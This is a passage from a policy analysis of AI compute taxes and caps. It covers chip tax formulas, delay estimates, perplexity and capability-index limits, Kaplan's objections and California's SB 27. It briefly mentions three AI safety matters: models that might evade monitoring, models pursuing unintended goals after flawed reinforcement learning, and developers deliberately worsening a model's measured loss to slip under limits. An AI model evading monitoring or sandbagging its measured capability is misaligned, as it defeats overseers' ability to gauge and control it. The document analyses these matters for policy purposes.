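| Specific tax per chip | $5,000 | $5,000 |
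| Specific tax as a share of the price | 33 percent | 17 percent |
| 25 percent tax per chip | $3,750 | $7,500 |
| Specific tax per trillion FLOP/s | $16.03 | $5.00 |
| 25 percent tax per trillion FLOP/s | $12.02 | $7.50 |
| Specific tax per trillion FLOP/s, adjusted for better algorithms | $16.03 | $0.64 |
| 25 percent tax per trillion FLOP/s, adjusted for better algorithms | $12.02 | $0.96 |

The specific (fixed-dollar) tax starts out heavier than the ad valorem (percentage) tax but ends up lighter. Per unit of speed, the specific tax falls by a factor of 3.2, because the chip's speed rises by that factor. The ad valorem tax falls only by a factor of 1.6, because the tax on each chip rises with its price. Better algorithms reduce both by a further factor of 7.8, so per unit of effective compute, the specific tax falls 25-fold in two years and the ad valorem tax about 13-fold.

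Unlike the result for the specific tax, the result for the ad valorem tax depends on the assumed prices. If the A100 cost $10,000, the ad valorem tax would start at $8.01 per trillion FLOP/s and barely fall before the adjustment for algorithms. An ad valorem tax therefore stays steady per FLOP/s when a chipmaker charges in proportion to speed, but falls when competition or better manufacturing makes computation cheaper.

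The two taxes are equal when a chip costs $20,000. If the price fell below that, the fixed-dollar tax would be higher, so legislators who expect prices to collapse might prefer it. It is also easier to administer, since officials only have to count chips. A percentage tax gives sellers a reason to understate the price, for example by selling a chip cheaply together with an expensive software contract.

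But a fixed dollar tax per chip also changes which chips people buy. It raises the cost of the A100 by a third and the H100 by a sixth, which makes the faster chip more attractive. The tax falls hardest on buyers of cheap, older chips, who are unlikely to be training frontier models. Manufacturers could also combine two processors in one package and pay the tax once, unless the law counted each processor as a chip.

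### How much time a tax buys

A tax makes computation more expensive at a time when progress is making it cheaper, so its effect can be expressed as a delay. Suppose a dollar buys g times as much effective compute each year, chips make up a share s of the cost of computing, and the tax rate is t. If buyers pay the whole tax, their cost of computing rises by a factor of 1 + ts. A developer with a fixed budget then gets less effective compute by the same factor, and catches up with the untaxed level after d years, when

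g^d = 1 + ts

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

d = ln(1 + ts) / ln(g)

If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and price-performance improves by a little under 50 percent a year, g is about 4.1. If chips are the only cost, s is 1, and a 25 percent tax delays a developer by 0.16 years, or about two months. A 100 percent tax delays it by about six months.

The next table applies the formula to several measures, assuming that they cover every developer and that buyers pay the full cost. It sets s to 1 for the measures that apply to chips. The deduction row assumes that a profitable company would otherwise have to spread the deduction evenly over five years, that the corporate tax rate is 21 percent, and that the interest rate is 8 percent. The electricity row assumes that an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and rents for $2.35 an hour.

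| Measure | Increase in the cost of computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas's electricity tax | 0.6 percent | a day and a half |
| No immediate deduction for equipment | 3 percent | a week |
| 15 percent of the seller's revenue | 18 percent | 1.4 months |
| 25 percent tax on chips | 25 percent | 1.9 months |
| 100 percent tax on chips | 100 percent | 5.9 months |
| 310 percent tax on chips | 310 percent | 1 year |

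The 15 percent payment raises the price by 18 percent because the seller keeps only 85 cents of each dollar. To cause a one-year delay, the tax would have to raise the price of a $30,000 chip to $123,000.

A constant percentage tax delays progress by d years but does not slow its rate after that, so a two-month delay in 2027 is still a two-month delay in 2030. The delay from a fixed dollar tax shrinks if chips keep getting faster and more expensive. In the two-chip example, a $5,000 tax delays a buyer of A100s by about 2.4 months and a buyer of H100s by only 1.3 months.

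Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay further. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of 2.8-fold, g is about 15, and the delay falls to one month for a 25 percent tax and three months for a 100 percent tax. At 1.9-fold a year, the rate in small models, the delays are about 2.6 and 8 months.

Chips are also not the whole cost of computing. A $30,000 H100 that runs for four years costs about 86 cents an hour before interest, while H100s rented for $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. The rest of the rental price covers electricity, networking, buildings and profit. On these figures, s is between about a third and a half, and a 25 percent tax on chips alone causes a delay of only three to four weeks. Extending the tax to whole servers, as officials reportedly considered for the tariff, would raise s and lengthen the delay.

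A new tax would also not apply to chips already in data centres. Their owners could keep training without paying it, and would even gain, because the tax would raise the value of those chips. This advantage would shrink as companies bought more chips, but at first the tax would burden newcomers more than established developers.

### Who pays when chips are scarce

The formula assumes that buyers pay the whole tax. Sellers may have to absorb some of it, whoever the law says must send the money. In a simple competitive model, the share that buyers bear is

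e_S / (e_S + e_D)

where e_S is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 percent, and e_D is the percentage by which demand falls. If factories can easily make more chips, e_S is large and buyers bear nearly all of the tax. If the factories are already running at full capacity, e_S is close to zero. Sellers then absorb the tax, because raising the price would leave them with unsold chips.

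Advanced chips have recently been closer to the second case. Suppose that supply grows by only 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in price and that developers have fixed budgets, so e_D equals 1. Buyers would bear a sixth of the tax, and the two-month delay from a 25 percent tax would shrink to about ten days. The government would collect substantial revenue, mostly from chipmakers' profits, but developers would buy nearly as many chips and train nearly the same models.

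Nvidia has more control over its prices than this model allows. Depending on how demand responds to price, a dominant seller may raise its prices by only about half of a tax or by more than the full amount. Over several years, lower profits could also discourage companies from building new chip factories. A tax that seems to have no effect during a shortage might therefore reduce the supply of chips later, although that effect would be hard to predict or time.

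If only one country, such as the United States, taxes chips, its buyers can bear most of the tax even while world supply is fixed. A chipmaker with customers elsewhere has no reason to accept less after tax from American buyers, so it sells more chips abroad until Americans pay the world price plus the tax. This delays American developers but not the world as a whole, since other developers get the chips that Americans no longer buy. The United States buys so many chips that the world price would probably fall somewhat, which would help foreign developers further.

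Ordinary price changes could easily hide the effect of a moderate tax. The rental price of an H100 rose 38 percent in the five months to March 2026, more than a 25 percent chip tax would have added.

### Growing budgets and better methods

The formula also assumes a fixed budget, while Epoch AI finds that spending on frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year. If that continues whatever the tax, the developer recovers the lost ground through extra money as well as through technical progress. With b for yearly growth in the budget, the delay becomes

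d = ln(1 + ts) / ln(b × g)

For b = 3.5 and g = 4.1, a 25 percent tax delays the developer by one month and a 100 percent tax by three.

A developer afraid of falling behind might raise its budget by enough to pay the tax, in which case there would be no delay until its money ran out. Investors might instead cut their funding because higher costs made AI look less profitable, and the delay would then be longer than the formula gives. Investors' response probably matters more than the tax's direct effect on chip prices, and it is harder to forecast.

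Developers can also spend less on chips and more on finding better algorithms. A chip tax doesn't apply to researchers' salaries, so it makes their work relatively cheaper. Suppose a 25 percent tax leads a developer to improve its algorithms 3-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. The tax initially reduces its effective compute by 20 percent, but the developer makes up the loss in a little over three years and then has more effective compute than it would have had without the tax.

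If the tax instead left researchers with too few chips for experiments and slowed algorithmic improvement to 2.6-fold a year, the developer would be 36 percent below the untaxed level after three years. In both examples, a small change in the pace of research has as much effect after about three years as the tax itself. Nobody has good evidence on whether a tax would speed up or slow down research, so even the direction of its long-run effect on capability is uncertain.

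The tax would cost efficient developers the least. A 25 percent chip tax would have added at most $1 million to the cost of Magic's $4 million base model, but perhaps more than $25 million for a developer who matched that model using DeepSeek V4 Pro's method. The tax therefore rewards the same efficiency gains that let capable models stay below a compute threshold.

### Whether to slow AI with a tax

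Supporters who want to protect workers care less about training runs than about when AI becomes cheaper than a person at a given job. The same formula applies to that date. If the cost of doing the job with AI falls fourfold a year, a 25 percent tax on all the computing involved delays the date by about two months, and a 100 percent tax delays it by six. Two months is very little time to retrain a workforce, and even six months is less than a school year.

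Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They add that the base of a tax on training shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

If a developer spends a fixed budget entirely on chips, though, raising revenue and delaying development don't conflict. A 25 percent tax takes a fifth of the budget and a 100 percent tax takes half, so both the revenue and the delay grow with the rate. The two aims conflict when developers respond by spending less or leaving the country. Better efficiency doesn't necessarily shrink the tax base either, because developers have so far used the savings to train better models and have also increased their spending. Gordon and Patel make a stronger case that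 the moderate rates governments usually choose would raise money without causing much delay.

In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, published by the Tax Foundation think tank, Muresianu makes an economic case against slowing AI at all, arguing that countries that adopt new technology slowly fall behind for decades. Muresianu compares a tax meant to slow AI to one designed to hold back railways in the nineteenth century, and cites evidence that tariffs on capital goods slowed investment and growth in the 1890s.

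Supporters could cite the same history in their favor, since it suggests that taxing equipment does slow a technology down. But the cost of railways didn't fall fourfold every year. A tax that delayed a slowly improving technology by years might delay AI by only weeks, in which case it would do less of the good supporters hope for and less of the harm Muresianu fears. Muresianu's objection would apply fully to rates of several hundred percent, which could delay AI by a year or more.

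Ramzanali argues that tax breaks already help pay for the AI boom and that taxes can discourage speculative investment. Ending a subsidy raises costs just as a tax does. However, the breaks for equipment are small compared with the pace of progress, as the one-week delay in the table illustrates. According to Leddy, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would also end the subsidies but expects companies to build the data centres without them.

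ITIF objects that a tax would push development abroad, which would limit how long one country's tax could delay AI companies. It reports that these companies are already looking for sites in Brazil and Mexico, and that the United Arab Emirates wants to become a data-centre hub. If building abroad raised the total cost of computing by 10 percent, companies would move once a US tax raised it by more than that. By the formula, a tax limited to the United States could then delay them by at most about 25 days, however high its rate.

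A government could raise that limit by making it more expensive to leave. In November 2026, Trump threatened American companies with "a tremendous tax" if they build AI data centres in other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He gave no details and had not yet told his own officials about the plan. He wanted to keep the data centres in the United States, but the penalty would also make a domestic chip tax harder for American companies to avoid. It would not affect foreign developers, who could still buy the chips that American companies no longer bought.

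## Tax rates tied to performance or capability

A percentage tax on chips delays developers once, and then progress continues at its old pace. To slow progress for longer, legislators would have to tie the tax to something that rises as the technology improves, such as the speed of chips, the efficiency of algorithms or the capability of finished models. Capability is closest to what worries legislators, but chip speed is much easier to measure.

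### Taxing chip speed

American export controls rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed × bit length

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. The tariff of January 2026 uses TPP to define the chips it covers.

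A tax of 31.25 cents per point of TPP would come to $5,000 on an H100 and about $1,560 on an A100. Both buyers would pay $5 per trillion FLOP/s, whereas a flat tax per chip would charge the A100 buyer more for the same performance. Legislators wouldn't have to revise the rate when faster chips appeared, and manufacturers couldn't reduce the tax by putting two processors in one package.

This tax also grows relative to the price of hardware as hardware gets cheaper. It starts at 17 percent of the price of a $30,000 H100. If price-performance improves by 45 percent a year, the tax on the same amount of speed reaches 51 percent of the price after three years. Under the earlier delay formula for chip taxes, the delay grows from 1.3 to 3.5 months. The tax would keep the cost of a trillion FLOP/s at $5 or more, however cheap chips became.

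Better algorithms still weaken the tax, because a chip's TPP doesn't depend on what its owner runs on it. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, the tax per unit of effective compute falls by 64 percent in the first year and by 95 percent over three years.

Like MTOPS, TPP ignores memory and networking. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the export limits. With a TPP of about 2,400, it would owe only about $740 in tax, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed often limits how quickly a model can produce text, which is most of the work of serving customers and a large part of reinforcement learning, so developers could move that work to lightly taxed chips.

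Consumers would pay the tax too. The RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, cost about $1,600 at its launch in 2022, and the tax on it would be about $1,650. Legislators would probably exempt gaming cards, and manufacturers could then design AI chips that qualified for the exemption.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest converting hours of use on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, adjusted for quality. Such a unit could account for memory and networking. But officials would have to choose the weights and revise them as training methods changed, and they took years to replace MTOPS.

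### A rate that follows unemployment

A tax rate can also depend on an outside statistic. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a House bill to tax major AI companies at rates tied to unemployment. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a company would owe the larger of two taxes, one on the value of tokens and the other on its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. The rates would start at 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would rise automatically as unemployment rises. The money would fund new jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly.

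At the starting rates, the token tax is the larger tax only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. That could happen if a company gave away much of its service and the law valued the free tokens at market prices.

The starting rates would cause little delay. A 3 percent tax on revenue raises prices by at most 3.1 percent, which amounts to a delay of about eight days under the delay formula. A two-month delay would require a tax of 20 percent of revenue.

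Unemployment is a convenient index because the government publishes it every month, AI companies can't manipulate it, and nobody has to test a model. It also suits a fund that creates jobs, since the tax brings in more when more people need work. But it is a poor measure of how capable or dangerous AI has become. A banking crisis would raise the tax even if AI had not improved, and a model that helped someone design a pathogen might not affect unemployment until it was too late to prevent harm. Even when AI does cause job losses, the rate would rise only after they had happened.

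### Raising the rate as algorithms improve

Legislators could instead raise a chip tax every year to make up for both cheaper chips and better algorithms. Suppose that effective compute per dollar again grows 4.1-fold a year (4.11 before rounding) and that the tax starts at 25 percent. The price of a unit of effective compute before tax falls by the same factor each year. To keep the tax on each unit constant, the rate after n years must be

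t = 0.25 × 4.11^n

A stricter aim would be to stop the full price of that unit, including the tax, from falling. That requires

t = 1.25 × 4.11^n − 1

| Years after the tax starts | Rate that keeps the tax per unit constant | Full price of a unit at that rate | Rate that keeps the full price constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 percent | 100 | 25 percent |
| 1 | 103 percent | 39 | 414 percent |
| 2 | 422 percent | 25 | 2,012 percent |
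| 3 | 1,736 percent | 21 | 8,578 percent |

The third column gives the full price as a percentage of its starting level. At the rates in the second column, the tax on a $30,000 chip would be about $31,000 after one year and $521,000 after three.

Keeping the tax per unit constant is a severe measure. The pre-tax price keeps falling but the tax doesn't, so the price including tax can never drop below a fifth of its starting level. A developer with a fixed budget could buy 2.5 times as much effective compute after one year, 4.7 times as much after three and never more than five times as much. If the rate stayed at 25 percent, the same developer could buy 69 times as much after three years. The rates in the last column would stop these gains immediately, although a developer whose budget grew 3.5-fold a year could still buy 3.5 times as much each year.

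These figures treat chips as the whole cost of computing. If chips are half the cost, the chip tax would have to reach 725 percent after one year to keep the full price constant.

The right rate also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers can't measure well. Keeping the tax per unit constant would require a rate of about 540 percent after three years if algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year, as in small models, and about 80,000 percent if they improve tenfold a year. An official could choose a rate from that range to suit almost any policy.

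### What very high rates would do

Developers would try to buy chips before each increase. Raising the tax from 25 to 103 percent increases the taxed price of a chip by 62 percent, while waiting a year gets a buyer only 45 percent more performance per dollar before tax. An announced schedule of increases could therefore bring forward some of the computation it was meant to delay. Every later improvement in algorithms would also let owners do more with chips bought early, without any further tax. A recurring charge, such as an annual fee on each installed chip, would cover those chips, but officials would have to keep track of them.

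A 414 percent tax would make smuggling very profitable. It would raise the price of a $30,000 chip to $154,000, so a smuggler could sell the chip for half the taxed price and still make $47,000 before other expenses. Companies could also avoid the tax legally by building data centres abroad, unless other countries adopted similar rates.

Politicians and executives have discussed much lower taxes. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, and that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10 percent tax on tokens. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans a stake in the companies through shares. The tax would transfer wealth without raising the price of chips.

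A 414 percent tax would take about 80 cents of every dollar spent on chips. Universities and hospitals would pay it along with frontier developers, and would have good reason to demand exemptions. Legislators willing to impose such a tax would probably do better to limit frontier training directly, which would not affect most other chip users.

### Charging for the model instead of the chip

Even a well-indexed chip tax does not tax capability directly, because capability belongs to a trained model and the government taxes a chip before anyone knows what it will be used for. One H100 may help to train a frontier model while an identical one is used to answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. A single rate would still favour efficient developers such as Magic.

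A tax on how chips are used would come closer to taxing capability. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to log every job on their chips, classify each by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish totals checked by an independent auditor. In their example, a company devotes 64 percent of its computation to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers. They propose limits rather than taxes, but a government could use the same records to tax only the chip-hours that go into capabilities research. Better algorithms would still weaken such a tax, because each chip-hour would accomplish more.

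Efficiency gains would not weaken a charge based on the finished model's measured capability. The measurement already reflects the chips, algorithms and data behind the model, so the charge for a given level could stay the same from year to year. It would have to apply when the developer first uses the model internally, because companies use their strongest systems before releasing them. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that the best result on Anthropic's curve belongs to an internal system rather than a product.

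A tax based on capability gives developers a reason to make their models look weak. Customers limit this somewhat, since a company would struggle to sell a model as the best available while paying tax on a mediocre score. Internal models aren't sold to customers, so taxing them this way would need a measure that developers can't easily manipulate.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

One possible measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on voluntary limits based partly on perplexity. He wasn't proposing a tax, but a tax on capability could use the same score.

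Suppose a test text has three tokens and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, about 0.77, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time.

According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), which reproduces part of the proposal, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A model at that level would typically give the correct token in OpenAI's test text a probability of about one half. OpenAI had already reported a model at 0.76. Getting from there to 0.70 would take about five months at the pace METR measured for 2026, compared with nearly three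 years at the earlier pace.

Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once developers reached the milestone, they could agree on the next limit.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's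 "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not give a number for the first limit, or name anyone to check compliance or punish violations.

A perplexity limit avoids much of what weakens a compute threshold. If a developer finds a way to reach the same log-perplexity with a tenth of the computation, a limit of 0.70 still stops it at the same point. Regulators wouldn't have to estimate algorithmic efficiency or lower the limit as pre-training methods improved.

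### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He values pretraining loss (log-perplexity) as a research tool and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss alone.

The best-supported objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence includes the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 described earlier, as well as several other models, whose figures Faisal reports. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

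| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator could therefore treat a low loss as evidence that a model is capable, but couldn't treat a high loss as evidence that it isn't.

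Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the company's scores on Epoch AI's public index rose from 126 to 152. A loss limit just below GPT-4's level would have done little to slow OpenAI's progress.

Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a developer could adjust its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, because it gives zero probability to every token with that letter.

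Scores can mislead even when no one cheats. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If a word is a single token and a model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. If the word is split into two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the average loss is 0.69, although the probability of the whole word is still 0.25. Magic's per-byte measure removes this difference, and a regulator could test every model on the same secret texts. Neither would stop a developer from deliberately making its model predict badly. Kaplan gives no example of a company doing this, but companies have had no limit to evade.

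Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will pursue unintended goals. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial settings in which models practise tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica writes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time below the limit to find better ways to train.

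Ivanov found that about half of recent open-weight progress came from something other than better prediction, which implies that a perplexity limit could slow progress by at most about half. If companies responded by moving more of their chips and researchers to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, the slowdown would be smaller.

Kaplan wants companies to track overall capability after training, whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, along with loss. Faisal reports that auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Together, these measures are harder to game than a single number, but the tests of evasion and research speed are still less standardised than loss.

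### A capability index as the base

Kaplan's example of a capability score is the composite scale in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. For each benchmark, the underlying statistical model assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so it can compare models that took different tests and add harder benchmarks as leading models master the old ones. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

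Unlike loss, the index reflects the effects of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models.

A government could charge, for example, $50 million for every point above 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 at the end of 2025, so it would have owed about $200 million. But its confidence interval runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so the bill could have been anywhere from $77 million to $419 million. Models with fewer test results have wider intervals. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 139.5 to 152.5. At the rate Ivanov cites, 16.6 points a year, the frontier takes about nine months to advance that far. Companies facing bills of that size would contest every point, although a standard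 set of official tests would narrow the uncertainty.

The index also averages over many skills, so a model with dangerous knowledge of biology and mediocre results elsewhere would incur little tax. A point doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of harm, so the $50 million price is arbitrary. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

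A law could combine perplexity with the index and apply to any model that crosses either limit. A developer would then have to manipulate two quite different measurements to avoid the law, whereas staying under either of SB 1047's limits was enough to avoid that bill.

### SB 27's limits on growth

California's Senate Bill 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day as AB 1, would let the state limit how quickly AI companies improve their models by capping the computation they use to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Large frontier developers would also have to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computation between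 reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

Mowshowitz describes the caps as proportional, meaning they limit the share of a company's computation that goes to AI research. The bill would also set minimum spending on safety and security, delay the use of new models for AI research, and might impose speed limits and absolute limits on capabilities. Mowshowitz endorses the bill because he considers the situation urgent, but writes that a year earlier the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have been too great.

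A fixed cap on the share of computation a company can use for research has the same weakness as a percentage tax. If the company's total computation grows 4.1-fold a year, its permitted research computation can grow just as fast, and better algorithms add to the gain. Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 percent. The company in their example devotes 64 percent to capabilities research, so the cap would cut that computation 4.3-fold. If total computation grew 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, the company would regain its original effective compute for research in about seven months.

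Larsen and Dean themselves estimate that a 15 percent cap on research computation from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. The cap would also limit experiments with new algorithms, which may explain why their estimate is longer. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to set up more durable controls.

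Quarterly adjustments could make the delay last longer. At the same growth rates, the office would have to lower the cap from 15 percent to about 1.3 percent within a year to keep effective compute for research constant. It could do this without new legislation, unlike the department that reviews SB 53's threshold, but the companies would put strong pressure on it every quarter.

Companies could also relabel their research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that a definition must still work when companies reframe their research to avoid it, and that reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. If the boundary were too hard to police, they would consider also counting narrow safety research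 and product development. That would make the cap harder to evade, but companies could no longer use spare computation for safety research without hitting the cap.

A limit on capability itself would apply whatever companies called their research and however efficient their algorithms were, but officials would need to measure growth precisely to enforce it. At 16.6 points a year, the frontier gains about four points on Epoch AI's index each quarter, less than the seven-point width of Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval. Officials therefore could not reliably tell in a single quarter whether a company had kept to a speed limit of half the current pace. They would have a better chance over a full year, but by then a company that had broken the limit might already have used the stronger model to build the next one.
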